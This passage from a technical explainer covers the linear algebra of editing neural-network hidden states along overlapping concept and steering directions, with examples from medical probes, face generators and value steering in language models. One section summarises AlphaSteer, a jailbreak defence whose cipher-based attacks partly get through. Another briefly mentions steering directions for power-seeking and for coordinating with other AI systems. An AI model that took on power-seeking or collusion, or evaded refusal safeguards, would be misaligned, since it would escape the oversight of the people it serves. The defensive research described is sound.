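Suppose the doctor first corrects the fracture reading to a target of 2.20, a probability of 90 percent, and then lowers the edema reading by 3. If the probes are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.1, the second edit lowers the fracture reading only slightly, to 1.90, or 87 percent. With a cosine of 0.6, the fracture reading drops to 0.40, or 60 percent. The probe still predicts a fracture, but lowering the edema reading by 5 instead of 3 would reverse that prediction.

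Even small overlaps can add up over a long sequence, because each later edit can shift the first concept's reading. Zhou and Gerych found a root-mean-square cosine of 0.171 among their visual concepts. With overlaps of that size, ten later edits that each change their own reading by 1, with unrelated signs, would typically move the first concept's reading about 0.5 away from its target. If the signs of the edits matched those of the cosines, the error could reach 1.7.

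One pass also makes sense if the concepts have a clear order of priority. The most important concept is corrected last, so it reaches its target regardless of overlaps. A doctor who is sure about edema and less sure about fracture would correct fracture first and accept some error there. In the example of A and B, however, whichever concept is corrected first ends up on the wrong side of zero. Getting both corrections right requires making more passes or solving for the two edits together.

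## Solving for all the target readings at once

Repeated sweeps only approach the joint projection, the nearest state that meets every target. Solving for all the targets at once gives it directly. The k targets are k linear equations in the edit, and the smallest edit that satisfies all of them accounts for how changing one reading shifts the others.

### Deriving the joint edit

The edit has to satisfy Wδ = r and should be as short as possible. With thirteen independent probes and 1,000 dimensions, δ can vary in 987 dimensions without changing any readings, so some solutions are far longer than others. *Constrained least squares*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Duchi, gives an example from mechanics. Ten forces, each lasting one second, must move a resting mass by one unit and leave it at rest. A force of 1 in the first second and −1 in the next does this, giving a force vector with a squared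 length of 2. The shortest solution uses gentle pushing and braking forces spread over all ten seconds and has a squared length of 0.0121.

The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the shortest solution. It attaches a multiplier to each of the k equations, collects the multipliers in a list λ, and forms the function

L(δ, λ) = δ·δ + λ·(Wδ − r)

At the constrained minimum, the derivatives with respect to δ and λ are both zero:

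2δ + Wᵀλ = 0 and Wδ = r

The first condition gives δ = −Wᵀλ/2, so the shortest edit is a weighted sum of the probe directions. Substituting this into the second gives −WWᵀλ/2 = r. Since WWᵀ is the Gram matrix G, λ = −2G⁻¹r, and therefore

δ = WᵀG⁻¹r

Boyd (2012) gives this derivation in *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations*, along with a short proof that no other solution is shorter. Any other edit that meets the targets has the form δ + z, where Wz = 0. The vector z is perpendicular to every probe direction, and therefore to δ, which is a weighted sum of those directions. By Pythagoras, the squared length of δ + z is ||δ||² + ||z||², which is larger than ||δ||² unless z is zero.

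With a single unit-length probe, G is the number 1 and the formula reduces to the single-concept edit. With several probes, G has an inverse only if no probe direction is a linear combination of the others. Redundant probes require a regularised inverse, which makes the edit somewhat less accurate.

The sum of the single-concept edits is Wᵀr. The joint edit uses the coefficients G⁻¹r in place of the requested changes r, giving WᵀG⁻¹r. If probes A and B have a cosine of 0.6, G⁻¹ has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 off it. Requested changes of 2 for A and −1 for B then give coefficients of 4.0625 for A and −3.4375 for B.

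| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before the edit | −1 | 0.5 |
| Change from 4.0625 w_A | +4.0625 | +2.4375 |
| Change from −3.4375 w_B | −2.0625 | −3.4375 |
| Reading after the edit | 1 | −0.5 |

The joint edit, (2, −2.75), brings both readings to their targets. It moves the hidden state to (1, −1.375), the same point the sweeps converge to. Its length is 3.40, compared with 1.61 for the summed edits, which missed both targets.

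### Dual directions

The columns of the matrix WᵀG⁻¹ are the *dual directions*, v₁ to v_k. Multiplying them by W gives GG⁻¹, the identity matrix, so adding v_i to the hidden state raises reading i by 1 and leaves the other k − 1 readings where they were. The joint edit is

δ = r₁v₁ + … + r_k v_k

This is again one edit per concept, each scaled by its requested change, but the edits no longer interfere. In the example, v_A is (1, −0.75) and v_B is (0, 1.25). Probe B has direction (0.6, 0.8), so its inner product with v_A is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

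The direction v_A is w_A with its component along w_B removed, scaled so that adding v_A to the hidden state raises A's reading by 1. If w_A and w_B overlap heavily, little remains after the removal, so the scaling factor is large. For two unit probes with cosine c, each dual direction has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 at c = 0.6 and 7.1 at c = 0.99.

A dual direction depends on the whole set of probes. If the doctor adds a probe for another finding, the dual direction for edema usually changes, because it must now leave the new reading unchanged too. Anyone who stores these directions must therefore recompute them whenever the list of concepts changes.

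For the thirteen probes with pairwise cosines of 0.1, the correction is small. Each dual direction is 1.06 times its own probe direction minus 0.05 times each of the others. To raise all thirteen readings by 1, the joint edit adds each probe direction with a coefficient of only 0.45, because the other twelve directions produce the rest of the change in each reading.

### Which joint edits are long

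Multiplying out the squared length of WᵀG⁻¹r gives a formula for the distance that a joint edit moves the hidden state:

||δ||² = rᵀG⁻¹r

For two unit probes with a cosine of c, this becomes

||δ||² = (r_A² − 2c r_A r_B + r_B²) / (1 − c²)

When c is positive, the middle term makes the edit shorter if the requested changes have the same sign and longer if they have opposite signs.

| Cosine c | Raise both readings by 1 | Raise A by 1, hold B | Raise A by 1, lower B by 1 |
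|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.05 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 2.29 | 4.47 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 7.09 | 14.14 |

When two unit-length probe directions have a cosine of 0.99, a step of length about 1 can raise both readings by 1, since the directions are nearly the same. Raising one reading by 1 and lowering the other by 1 requires a step about 14 times as long, along the difference between the two directions. The hyperplanes for the two targets are nearly parallel, so they meet only far from the current state unless the targets require nearly equal changes in the two readings.

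The shortest edit that raises A by 1 is A's single-concept edit, which has a length of 1 and raises B by c. Any other target change in B requires a longer edit. For two concepts with a negative cosine, such as mutually exclusive colours, raising both readings by equal amounts takes a longer edit than raising one and lowering the other by those amounts, the opposite of what happens when the cosine is positive.

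Suppose the doctor wants to lower the edema reading by 3 and raise the fracture reading by 2. The edit has a length of 3.61 if the two directions are orthogonal, 5.62 if their cosine is 0.6, and 3.01 if it is −0.6.

With more than two probes, the eigenvectors of G replace "together" and "apart". The part of the request along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds its squared size divided by λ to the squared length of the edit. The edits for two requests of the same size can therefore differ in squared length by a factor of up to κ, the condition number of G.

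Long edits also depend more on details of the probes that may be accidental. When Gao and colleagues refitted a probe on slightly different examples, the resulting probes typically had a cosine of 0.90 with each other. If the probes for two concepts have a cosine of 0.9, they differ no more than two fits of the same probe. A joint edit that separates the readings of those concepts would rely on that difference.

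### Computing the edit

Solving the equations takes little computing time because the matrix to invert is only k × k, however many dimensions the hidden state has. *Numerical linear algebra background*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, lists the number of additions and multiplications in each standard operation. The last column gives these counts for thirteen probes and 4,096 dimensions.

| Step | Operations | k = 13, d = 4,096 |
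|---|---|---|
| Form the Gram matrix G | k²d | 692,000 |
| Factor G into triangular matrices | k³/3 | 730 |
| Read all the probes | 2kd | 106,000 |
| Solve for the coefficients | 2k² | 340 |
| Combine the probe directions | 2kd | 106,000 |

The first two steps involve only the probes, so their result can be computed once and reused for every input and request. After that, each exact edit takes about 4kd operations, or 213,000 here, which is about the same as one approximate sweep of sequential corrections. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token.

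Boyd and his co-authors note that programmers almost never compute an inverse like G⁻¹ explicitly, because factoring the matrix and solving with the factors takes less computation. A variant in Boyd's 2012 lecture factors Wᵀ without forming G, which preserves more precision when the directions nearly coincide.

### Four values in answers about the climate

Pan and colleagues apply the factor G⁻¹ to steering vectors, in the largest test of the joint solution on generated text. Their goal is to let users set the emphasis of an answer with a list of numbers, such as 0.7 for one value and 0.3 for another, because people differ in what they want emphasized. An economist who asks about investing in nuclear energy may want costs weighed against benefits, while an environmental justice advocate may care more about who lives near the plants.

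This list is the requested change r. Unlike in the doctor's case, r doesn't depend on the current readings, so every question gets the same edit. Here the rows of W are steering directions instead of probe directions, so a "reading" is the hidden state's inner product with a steering direction.

The questions came from StackExchange, 1,255 in all. A language model labelled them for twelve candidate values, which Pan and colleagues merged into four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics (mostly duties to later generations and to ecosystems). They then derived four families of directions:

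- *Contrast* directions are the mean difference between hidden states when the model receives a persona that stresses the value and when it receives a neutral prompt, averaged over all the questions.
- *ActAdd* directions come from a single pair of contrasting prompts.
- *RepE* directions are the first principal component of the contrasting hidden states, meaning the axis along which they vary most.
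- *Probe* directions are the weights of a classifier that detects whether a question involves the value.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with a second set on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Family | Cosines between values, 3B | κ, 3B | κ, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.54 to 0.87 | 24.4 | 16.4 |
| ActAdd | 0.34 to 0.81 | 14.2 | 11.5 |
| RepE | −0.66 to 0.58 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Probe | −0.12 to 0.21 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

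The contrast directions share a large common part. On the 3B model, one eigenvector accounts for 77 percent of the sum of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues and weights all four values about equally. Pan and colleagues interpret it as a general shift towards opinionated answers. Steering towards any one value without correction therefore pushes the model towards all of them.

The correction subtracts this common part. Calculated from the published cosines, the corrected edit for social justice is about 4.7 times the social justice direction, minus 3.1 times the future ethics direction and 1.2 times the technology and economics direction, with almost no contribution from the accuracy direction.

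### How much the correction helped

In the main experiments, each edit was meant to change one value and leave the other three unchanged. Another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, judged whether the steered or unsteered answer to the same question placed more emphasis on a given value. It voted three times per comparison, and ties counted as half. The *target effect* is the share of comparisons that the steered answer won on the target value, and *spillover* is its average share on the other three. A share of 50 percent means steering had no effect on emphasis. The *net steering effect* is the target effect minus spillover.

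On the 3B model, with 200 questions, the correction raised this measure for all three families with heavy overlap.

| Directions, 3B model | Net effect, uncorrected | Net effect, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| RepE | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| ActAdd | 3.2% | 6.4% |

Most of the gain for contrast directions came from reduced spillover, which fell from 49.4 to 42.9 percent, while the target effect rose only from 55.2 to 56.8 percent. For RepE, the target effect rose and spillover barely changed. Uncorrected probe directions scored 5.8 percent, and correcting them brought no improvement, as expected for directions that hardly overlap. An earlier method that adds each value's direction at a different layer scored 1.5 percent.

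One printed example is a question about how pollution in Los Angeles compares with that of the 1970s. With uncorrected steering towards social justice, the model gave a purely technical comparison. With the correction, it kept the figures but related them to low-income and minority residents.

The effects on the 8B model were much smaller. With 100 questions, the main text reports an increase from 1.6 to 6.0 percent for ActAdd, from 1.0 to 4.2 for RepE and from 1.0 to 3.4 for contrast. The fuller table in the appendix gives 1.9 to 3.3, 2.3 to 2.7 and 1.2 to 4.0 for the same three methods. Both sets of figures show an improvement with the correction, but its size at this scale is uncertain. On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, contrast directions improved from 2.5 to 7.2 percent over 50 questions.

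The advantage persisted with more values on the 3B model, although the directions became far more redundant. With eight values, κ was 158 and the net effect rose from −3.5 to 9.0 percent. With all twelve, κ was 330 and the net effect rose from 6.0 to 17.8 percent. A new set of four values for medical ethics had a κ of only 5.3, but its gain was larger than the one for climate, from 2.5 to 14.2 percent. Most of that gain came from one value, the use of evidence.

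It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the change in direction alone, because Pan and colleagues did not report whether the corrected and uncorrected edits were equally long. They chose a strength at which the edit was about 15 percent as long as the hidden state. If both kinds of edit used the same multiplier, the cost formula implies that the corrected edits were between 1.3 times (accuracy) and 2.2 times (social justice) as long as the uncorrected ones. Extra length alone can help. In a trial with 20 questions, tripling the multiplier raised the net effect of uncorrected steering from −0.6 to 11.7 percent. But extra length is unlikely to explain the reduced spillover, because spillover from uncorrected steering stayed between 63 and 65 percent over that range, while spillover from corrected steering fell from 65 to 47 percent.

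Human annotators rated 240 of the comparisons. On the target value, they preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one in 33 percent of cases with the correction and 15 percent without it. On the other values, they did so in 14 percent with it and 12 percent without it. Ties counted against the steered answer here, so these rates aren't comparable with the judge's percentages. The annotators' ratings support a stronger effect on the target with the correction, but they don't show the drop in spillover that produced most of the gain in the judge's ratings.

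Steering lowered fluency only slightly, from an average of 4.16 on a five-point scale to 3.98 without the correction and 4.00 with it. But a plain instruction to emphasise the value had a net effect of 16.9 percent, against 14.0 percent for corrected steering, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining the instruction with corrected steering at half strength gave a net effect of 27.7 percent on 100 questions. Steering is therefore most useful as an addition to the prompt, or where someone needs numerical weights.

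### Requests for two values together

Users will often want to set more than one value at a time, and the evidence for the correction is weaker in these cases. Across five such combinations on the 3B model, the average net effect was 1.9 percent with the correction and −2.6 percent without it, but the difference was not significant.

The benefit of the correction seemed to depend on how much the requested values overlapped. For accuracy and social justice, which had a cosine of 0.54, the correction raised the net effect from −5.0 to 5.5 percent. For social justice and future ethics, which had a cosine of 0.87, it lowered the net effect from 15.5 to 3.5 percent, although this comparison used only 50 questions.

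Pan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the large opposing coefficients needed to separate similar directions, but their cosines don't fully support this explanation. The coefficients for accuracy and social justice, where the correction helped most, are about as large as those for technology and future ethics, where it did slightly worse than no correction.

They propose a relaxed version that replaces G⁻¹ with (G + βI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and a larger β gives smaller coefficients. When the request is to raise only the social justice reading by 1, setting β to 0.1 reduces the length of the coefficient vector from 5.9 to 3.3. The social justice reading then rises by only 0.72, and the future ethics reading rises by 0.17 instead of staying fixed. They did not test whether this improves answers in the cases where the full correction did worse.

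### Exact readings and inexact text

The equation Wδ = r holds for every hidden state and request, but only for the readings in W and only at the edited layer. The derivation does not involve the later layers, which turn the edited state into text.

The results for single values show that the text did not always follow the readings. The corrected edit for future ethics raised its reading by the full requested amount, yet the steered answers won only 48.8 percent of the comparisons on future ethics, slightly less than chance. The edits left the readings of the three other values unchanged, so spillover should have been 50 percent if the text followed the readings. It was 42.9 percent, so the steered answers emphasised those values less than unsteered answers did. Perhaps an answer of limited length that gives more space to one value has less left for the others. The net steering effect counts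 this suppression as a success, although the edits were meant to leave those values unchanged.

The gap arises partly because the edits are large. Pan and colleagues estimate that a linear approximation of the model's response is accurate only for edits below about 1 percent of the hidden state's length, but they needed edits of 15 percent for a visible effect. The response also varied by question, with corrected contrast steering having an average net effect of 21.5 percent on questions that already involved the target value and 8.2 percent on the others.

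Holding one set of readings fixed also does not guarantee that another set for the same concepts stays fixed. On the 8B model, the probe and contrast directions for the same value were nearly orthogonal, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09. An edit that leaves the contrast reading for social justice unchanged can therefore still change the social justice probe's reading, unless W includes that probe too.

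The same limit applies when the targets are probe readings. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) found this in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, using a model that predicts the next view of two moving discs. Linear probes recovered both discs' positions and velocities from its hidden state, giving eight readings. To move one disc, the researchers used the joint projection, computed on a rescaled hidden state, with new targets for that disc's position and the old values for everything else. At full strength, this edit gives all eight target readings exactly. Steering with these probes still failed to make the model predict the view with the disc in its new position.

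## Holding other probe readings unchanged

The joint edit brings chosen readings to their targets but lets every other reading change. The doctor who corrects edema and fracture agrees with the network's other eleven predictions, so the edit should not change them. A concept whose reading must stay the same is a *protected concept*. The same method can protect it if the doctor requests a change of zero in its reading.

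### A requested change of zero

We can protect a concept by adding its probe direction to W as another row and setting the matching entry of r to zero. The shortest solution is again a sum of dual directions, each multiplied by its requested change, so the terms for protected concepts are zero. The protected probes still affect the edit because the remaining dual directions depend on all the probes.

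A second derivation leads to the same edit. Stack the protected directions as the rows of a matrix U. The condition Uδ = 0 confines the edit to the *null space* of U, the set of vectors at right angles to every protected direction. The matrix

P = I − Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹U

projects a vector onto this null space by removing its part in the span of the protected directions, meaning the part that some weighted sum of them can reproduce. An edit in the null space is perpendicular to the removed part of w, so it changes the target reading only through Pw. The single-concept formula therefore applies with Pw in place of w:

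δ = r Pw / ||Pw||²

Suppose an edit should raise A's reading by 2 and leave B's unchanged, where the probe directions are w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of w_A along w_B leaves Pw_A = (0.64, −0.48), which has a squared length of 0.64. The edit is 2/0.64 times this vector, or (2, −1.5), which is twice A's dual direction. It has length 2.5. Editing along w_A alone would need a length of only 2, but it would also raise B's reading by 1.2. Projecting that shorter edit without dividing by ||Pw_A||² would leave B unchanged but raise A by only 1.28.

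### The extra length

The target direction w has length 1. Let R² be the share of its squared length that lies in the span of the protected directions. The rest, 1 − R², is the squared length of Pw, so protection multiplies the length of the edit by

1 / √(1 − R²)

With one protected concept, R² is the squared cosine between the two directions, and a negative cosine costs as much as a positive one.

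| Cosine | R² | Length relative to the unprotected edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 7.09 |

Values like the middle one occur in practice. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, report a correlation of 0.87 between a language model's steering directions for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AI systems. An edit that changes one while holding the other fixed must be twice as long as an edit that lets the other change.

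Holding many readings fixed adds little to the length of an edit if the probes overlap only slightly. Among thirteen probes with pairwise cosines of 0.1, holding the other twelve readings fixed while changing one lengthens the edit by 3 percent. If the doctor's probes overlap like this, lowering edema by 3 and raising fracture by 2 takes an edit of length 3.79, to two decimals, whether or not it holds the other eleven readings fixed. Without protection, each of those eleven would fall by 0.09.

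### Older faces without a change of gender

Researchers have used this kind of projection in image generation. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) can turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces from codes of 512 numbers and scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they fitted a linear classifier to the codes of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces. They called the method InterFaceGAN.

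Moving a code along the age direction tended to make the face male as well as older. The cosine between the age and gender directions was 0.49. To reduce this side effect, they used *conditional manipulation*, which moves the code along n₁ − (n₁·n₂) n₂, where n₁ is the direction to change and n₂ the direction to preserve. This is Pw for one protected attribute. In their example images, the faces then aged with little change in gender.

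They also added eyeglasses while preserving age and gender. The eyeglasses direction had a cosine of 0.38 with age and 0.52 with gender, which gives an R² of 0.29 and an edit 19 percent longer. In a follow-up, *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) caution that projection cannot easily separate two attributes that share a subspace, but they expect this to be rare in a space with many dimensions.

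### How many readings an edit can hold

Each independent protected reading removes one dimension from the space of possible edits, so in d dimensions an edit can change one reading while holding at most d − 1 others unchanged. The required edit gets longer well before that limit. If the directions are random, m protected readings give an average R² of m/d, which lengthens the edit by a factor of about 1/√(1 − m/d).

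Animals with Attributes 2, one of the datasets that Laguna and colleagues used, has 85 yes-or-no attributes. With random directions, changing one attribute while holding the other 84 unchanged would require the following.

| Dimensions of the hidden state | Approximate length factor |
|---|---|
| 84 or fewer | no such edit exists |
| 85 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 512 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 |

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses 892 concepts for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. An edit to a hidden state with 512 dimensions cannot change one of 892 readings and hold the rest fixed unless many of the readings are redundant.

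Redundancy causes a different problem, and the animal dataset has a lot of it. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced *Animals with Attributes 2*, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and one list of attributes per kind. Researchers copy each list to the individual images, as in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022). All images of grizzly bears therefore have the same 85 labels, and the dataset contains at most 50 different patterns of labels.

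A difference of means between images with and without an attribute is a weighted sum of the 50 average hidden states, one per kind of animal, with weights that add up to zero. Such sums span at most 49 dimensions, however large the hidden state is. The 85 probe directions are therefore linearly dependent, and an edit that leaves 84 of the readings unchanged will usually leave the last one unchanged too. Directions from ordinary least-squares regression have the same limit. Logistic probes can exceed it, but the images show one attribute changing alone only if two kinds of animal differ in just that attribute.

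### Protecting prompts instead of readings

*AlphaSteer* also uses a null space, but to protect something else. Its purpose is to make language models refuse *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Adding a refusal direction to every hidden state achieves this, but the model then refuses many harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, therefore make the edit depend on the hidden state:

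δ = λΔh

The matrix Δ is d × d, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The columns of a second matrix, H, are the hidden states of many harmless prompts. Δ must satisfy ΔH = 0, so the edit vanishes for these prompts. Within this constraint, Δ is fitted so that Δh is close to the refusal direction when h comes from a harmful prompt.

They tested three models against seven kinds of jailbreak and measured usefulness as the average score on four benchmarks of harmless questions, instructions and mathematics.

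| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: no steering | Refusal direction | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: no steering | Refusal direction | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1% | 29.1% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6% | 19.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 2.4% | 62.4% |

The constraint preserved nearly all of the usefulness that the plain refusal direction destroyed. On Llama, however, the defence stopped only 63 percent of the attacks that hide the request in a cipher.

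Protecting chosen probe readings keeps those few values fixed while the edit changes the hidden state. AlphaSteer leaves the entire hidden state of a harmless prompt almost unchanged, including all the concepts that have no probe, but it protects nothing in a harmful prompt. In the doctor's case, a constraint like AlphaSteer's could keep a correction from affecting other patients' X-rays, but it would not keep the eleven findings on this X-ray fixed.

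The limit on dimensions applies here too. If the harmless states span all d dimensions, the only matrix Δ that satisfies ΔH = 0 is the zero matrix. Sheng and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the directions in which the harmless states vary least, so their method only approximately preserves those states. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that take images as well as text.

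### When to let a related reading move

Suppose someone raises the "has wings" reading of a hidden state that reads as "not a bird". Keeping the bird reading unchanged means the edited state must represent something with wings that is not a bird. A network trained on images of bats and aeroplanes has hidden states for such things. If the training images contained only birds and fish, no input produces such a state, and the later layers were never trained on anything like it. A language model may similarly have few states that are warm but not sycophantic.

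Letting the bird reading move avoids this request but gives up control over how much it changes. With a cosine of 0.6 between the two probes, raising "has wings" by 2 raises "bird" by 1.2, whether or not wings are good evidence of a bird in this picture. The cosine depends on how the probes were fitted and on which concepts happened to co-occur in the examples.

Whether to hold the other readings unchanged should probably depend on what the person knows. If the doctor has checked the X-ray for all thirteen findings, the doctor has evidence for the other eleven predictions, and the edit should hold them. If the doctor has looked only for edema and fracture, the other predictions may need revising. For instance, a patient without edema may also be less likely to have fluid around the lungs.

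Whether to hold other readings unchanged also depends on the purpose of the edit. A user who asks what the network would predict for the same bird with black wings wants the other attributes to stay fixed, even if the combination is unusual. But when a user corrects a mistake, the correction is new evidence about the picture, so related predictions should reflect it.

### Updating the other concepts after a correction

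In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) estimate how far related predictions should move when a user sets one concept. If a user tells an ordinary concept bottleneck model that a bird is mainly yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown stays the same. Their model learns which concepts go together, so it raises that probability.

For each image, the model predicts a normal distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the logits vary together. Let S be the concepts that the user corrects, O the others, and t_S the new logits for S. The updated mean for the others is

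μ_O + Σ_OS Σ_SS⁻¹ (t_S − μ_S)

where Σ_OS contains the covariances between the two groups. With one correction and equal variances, each other logit moves by the correlation times the correction. If "mainly yellow" rises by 2 and its correlation with "yellow crown" is 0.6, the logit for the crown rises by 1.2.

The user answers only yes or no, so the logits t_S have to be set some other way. If they are set to a fixed percentile from the training data, they can be lower than a prediction that was already high, and the update then pushes related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead use the logits that best fit the user's answers within a 99 percent confidence region around the prediction.

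The increase of 1.2 is also the interference that A's edit causes in B. In general, the smallest edit changes the unprotected readings by G_OS G_SS⁻¹ r, which is the same formula with the Gram matrix in place of the covariance. The two agree if the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Latent codes in the first face generator meet this condition by design, and the correlations in its pictures were close to the cosines. For age and gender, the correlation was 0.42 and the cosine was 0.49. Hidden states inside a trained network generally do not meet the condition, so how much an unprotected reading changes is usually a poor estimate of how the concepts are related.

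An editor could instead use the learned covariances to set a target for the related concept. If the covariances imply that B should rise by 0.6 when A rises by 2, the edit that makes both changes has length 2.14. The length would be 2 if B were left free and 2.5 if B were held fixed.

In bottleneck models, such updates can make many corrections unnecessary. Park compared three models on photographs of 200 bird species, with a simulated user who answered questions about the most uncertain concepts first. After five correct answers, the model without updates classified 76.8 percent of the photographs correctly, the stochastic model 87.5 percent, and Park's model 96.9 percent.

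Park's model sorts images into latent classes, each with a typical combination of concepts, and assumes that the concepts are independent within a class. Suppose the probability of wearing earrings and the probability of wearing a necklace are both 0.9 for dressed-up people and 0.1 for everyone else. If the two classes are equally likely, the probability of a necklace is 0.5. Once a user confirms the earrings, the probability that the person is dressed up rises to 0.9, and the probability of a necklace rises to 0.82. This calculation is exact under the model's assumptions. The stochastic model depends on its chosen logits, and Park found that its accuracy fell after the first few corrections on two other image collections. Park attributes this to large changes to very uncertain concepts, which can move other concepts in the wrong direction.

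Updating also spreads the user's mistakes. With correct answers, average accuracy over the whole series of corrections was 96.0 percent without updates, 98.0 percent for the stochastic model and 99.3 percent for Park's model. When Park made a fifth of the answers wrong, these figures fell to 83.0, 82.7 and 82.3 percent. Accounting for the error rate raised the accuracy of Park's model to 93.7 percent, because the model could then give less weight to an answer that did not fit the others.

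### What a fixed reading leaves unprotected

Holding a probe's reading unchanged fixes one weighted sum of the hidden state, but the network may also represent the concept in other ways. If two fits of the same probe have a cosine similarity of 0.90, an edit of length 2.5 that leaves the first fit's reading unchanged can still move the second fit's reading by up to 1.09.

Shen and colleagues found a related problem in StyleGAN, a generator that first converts the random code into a second vector. In the space of these second vectors, the age and eyeglasses directions were almost orthogonal, so projection hardly changed the age direction. Moving along the age direction still added eyeglasses to faces, even though it barely changed the eyeglasses reading. *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search* (2021) compared several methods on conditional edits of this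 kind, and InterFaceGAN often failed to preserve the protected attribute. In one example with a real photograph, editing age with InterFaceGAN also changed the eyeglasses.

Holding other probe readings unchanged does not protect concepts that have no probe, and it can change them more than the original edit would. In the example of A and B, A's own edit, (2, 0), would not affect a third, unprobed concept with direction (0, 1). The edit that holds B unchanged, (2, −1.5), would lower the third concept by 1.5, because cancelling the change in B requires moving against the third concept's direction.

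Something similar may have happened in one of the face edits, which changed gender while holding age and eyeglasses fixed. The hair blended into the background, and Shen and colleagues suggest fitting a direction for the background and holding it fixed too. This works only for side effects that someone has noticed and can label. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, adding variables for information missing from the list of concepts and letting corrections update them too.

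## Making the concept directions independent before editing

The joint edit keeps the original probe directions and changes only how much of each it adds. Another approach replaces the directions with new ones at right angles to each other, so that an edit along one has no effect along the others. This does not guarantee that the original probes' outputs will reach their targets, because those outputs still depend on the old directions.

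### Two ways to make directions perpendicular

*Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation* processes the directions in order. It leaves the first unchanged, subtracts from each later one its components along the directions already processed, and rescales the remainder to length 1. In the running example, w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8). If A comes first, B is left with w_B − 0.6w_A = (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). If B comes first, it keeps (0.6, 0.8) and A's direction becomes (0.8, −0.6).

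*Symmetric orthogonalisation*, or Löwdin's method, replaces W with

G^(−1/2) W

where G^(−1/2) is the symmetric, positive definite matrix whose square is G⁻¹. The new directions are perpendicular because their own Gram matrix is G^(−1/2) G G^(−1/2), the identity. *LOCU* (2026), which uses the method to combine updates when training a model under several constraints, points out that the result does not depend on the order of the directions. Every concept gives way a little. Two directions turn away from each other by equal angles, as *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) illustrates for pairs of quantum states. A and B start 53 degrees apart, so each turns by about 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95).

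The more two directions overlap, the more orthogonalizing changes them. If two directions have a cosine of 0.87, the second direction after Gram-Schmidt has a cosine of only 0.49 with its original. With the symmetric method, both new directions have a cosine of 0.86 with their originals.

### Whether the original probes reach their targets

Probes A and B read −1 and 0.5, and their targets are 1 and −0.5, so the requested changes are 2 and −1. The table compares the results of adding these amounts along each set of directions with the result of the joint edit.

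| Directions | Edit | A's final reading | B's final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gram-Schmidt, A first | (2, −1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gram-Schmidt, B first | (1, −2) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Symmetric | (1.58, −1.58) | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Joint edit | (2, −2.75) | 1 | −0.5 |

With Gram-Schmidt, the first concept reaches its target because all later directions are perpendicular to its direction. With sequential correction, the last concept reaches its target. With the symmetric method, neither the first nor the last concept does.

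Different coefficients fix this. They are 2 and −2.75 for Gram-Schmidt with A first, and 2.77 and −1.98 for the symmetric directions. Both pairs produce the joint edit, (2, −2.75), because the new directions span the same plane as the original ones and only one weighted sum of the original directions gives both requested changes. Perpendicular directions can make the joint edit easier to compute, but they do not change the exact solution.

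Someone could instead redefine each concept as what its new direction measures. Every edit is then exact, but B's new reading leaves out everything that B's probe shares with A's. This may suit a steering vector, which usually has no externally set numerical target, but not the doctor, who wants to correct the original probe's prediction.

Removing the shared part can also weaken steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making personality directions strictly orthogonal reduced their overlap but made steering substantially less effective. The paper suggests that the new directions leave the model's natural range of hidden states. A smaller correction might have been enough, since directions can overlap more in the hidden state than their effects do in the text. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60, yet steering towards nervousness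 changed carelessness only 18 percent as much as it changed nervousness.

### Setting a trait's coordinate

Ogasawara and colleagues change ordinary steering in two ways. They set a trait to a chosen strength instead of shifting every hidden state by the same amount, and they measure the traits in new coordinates.

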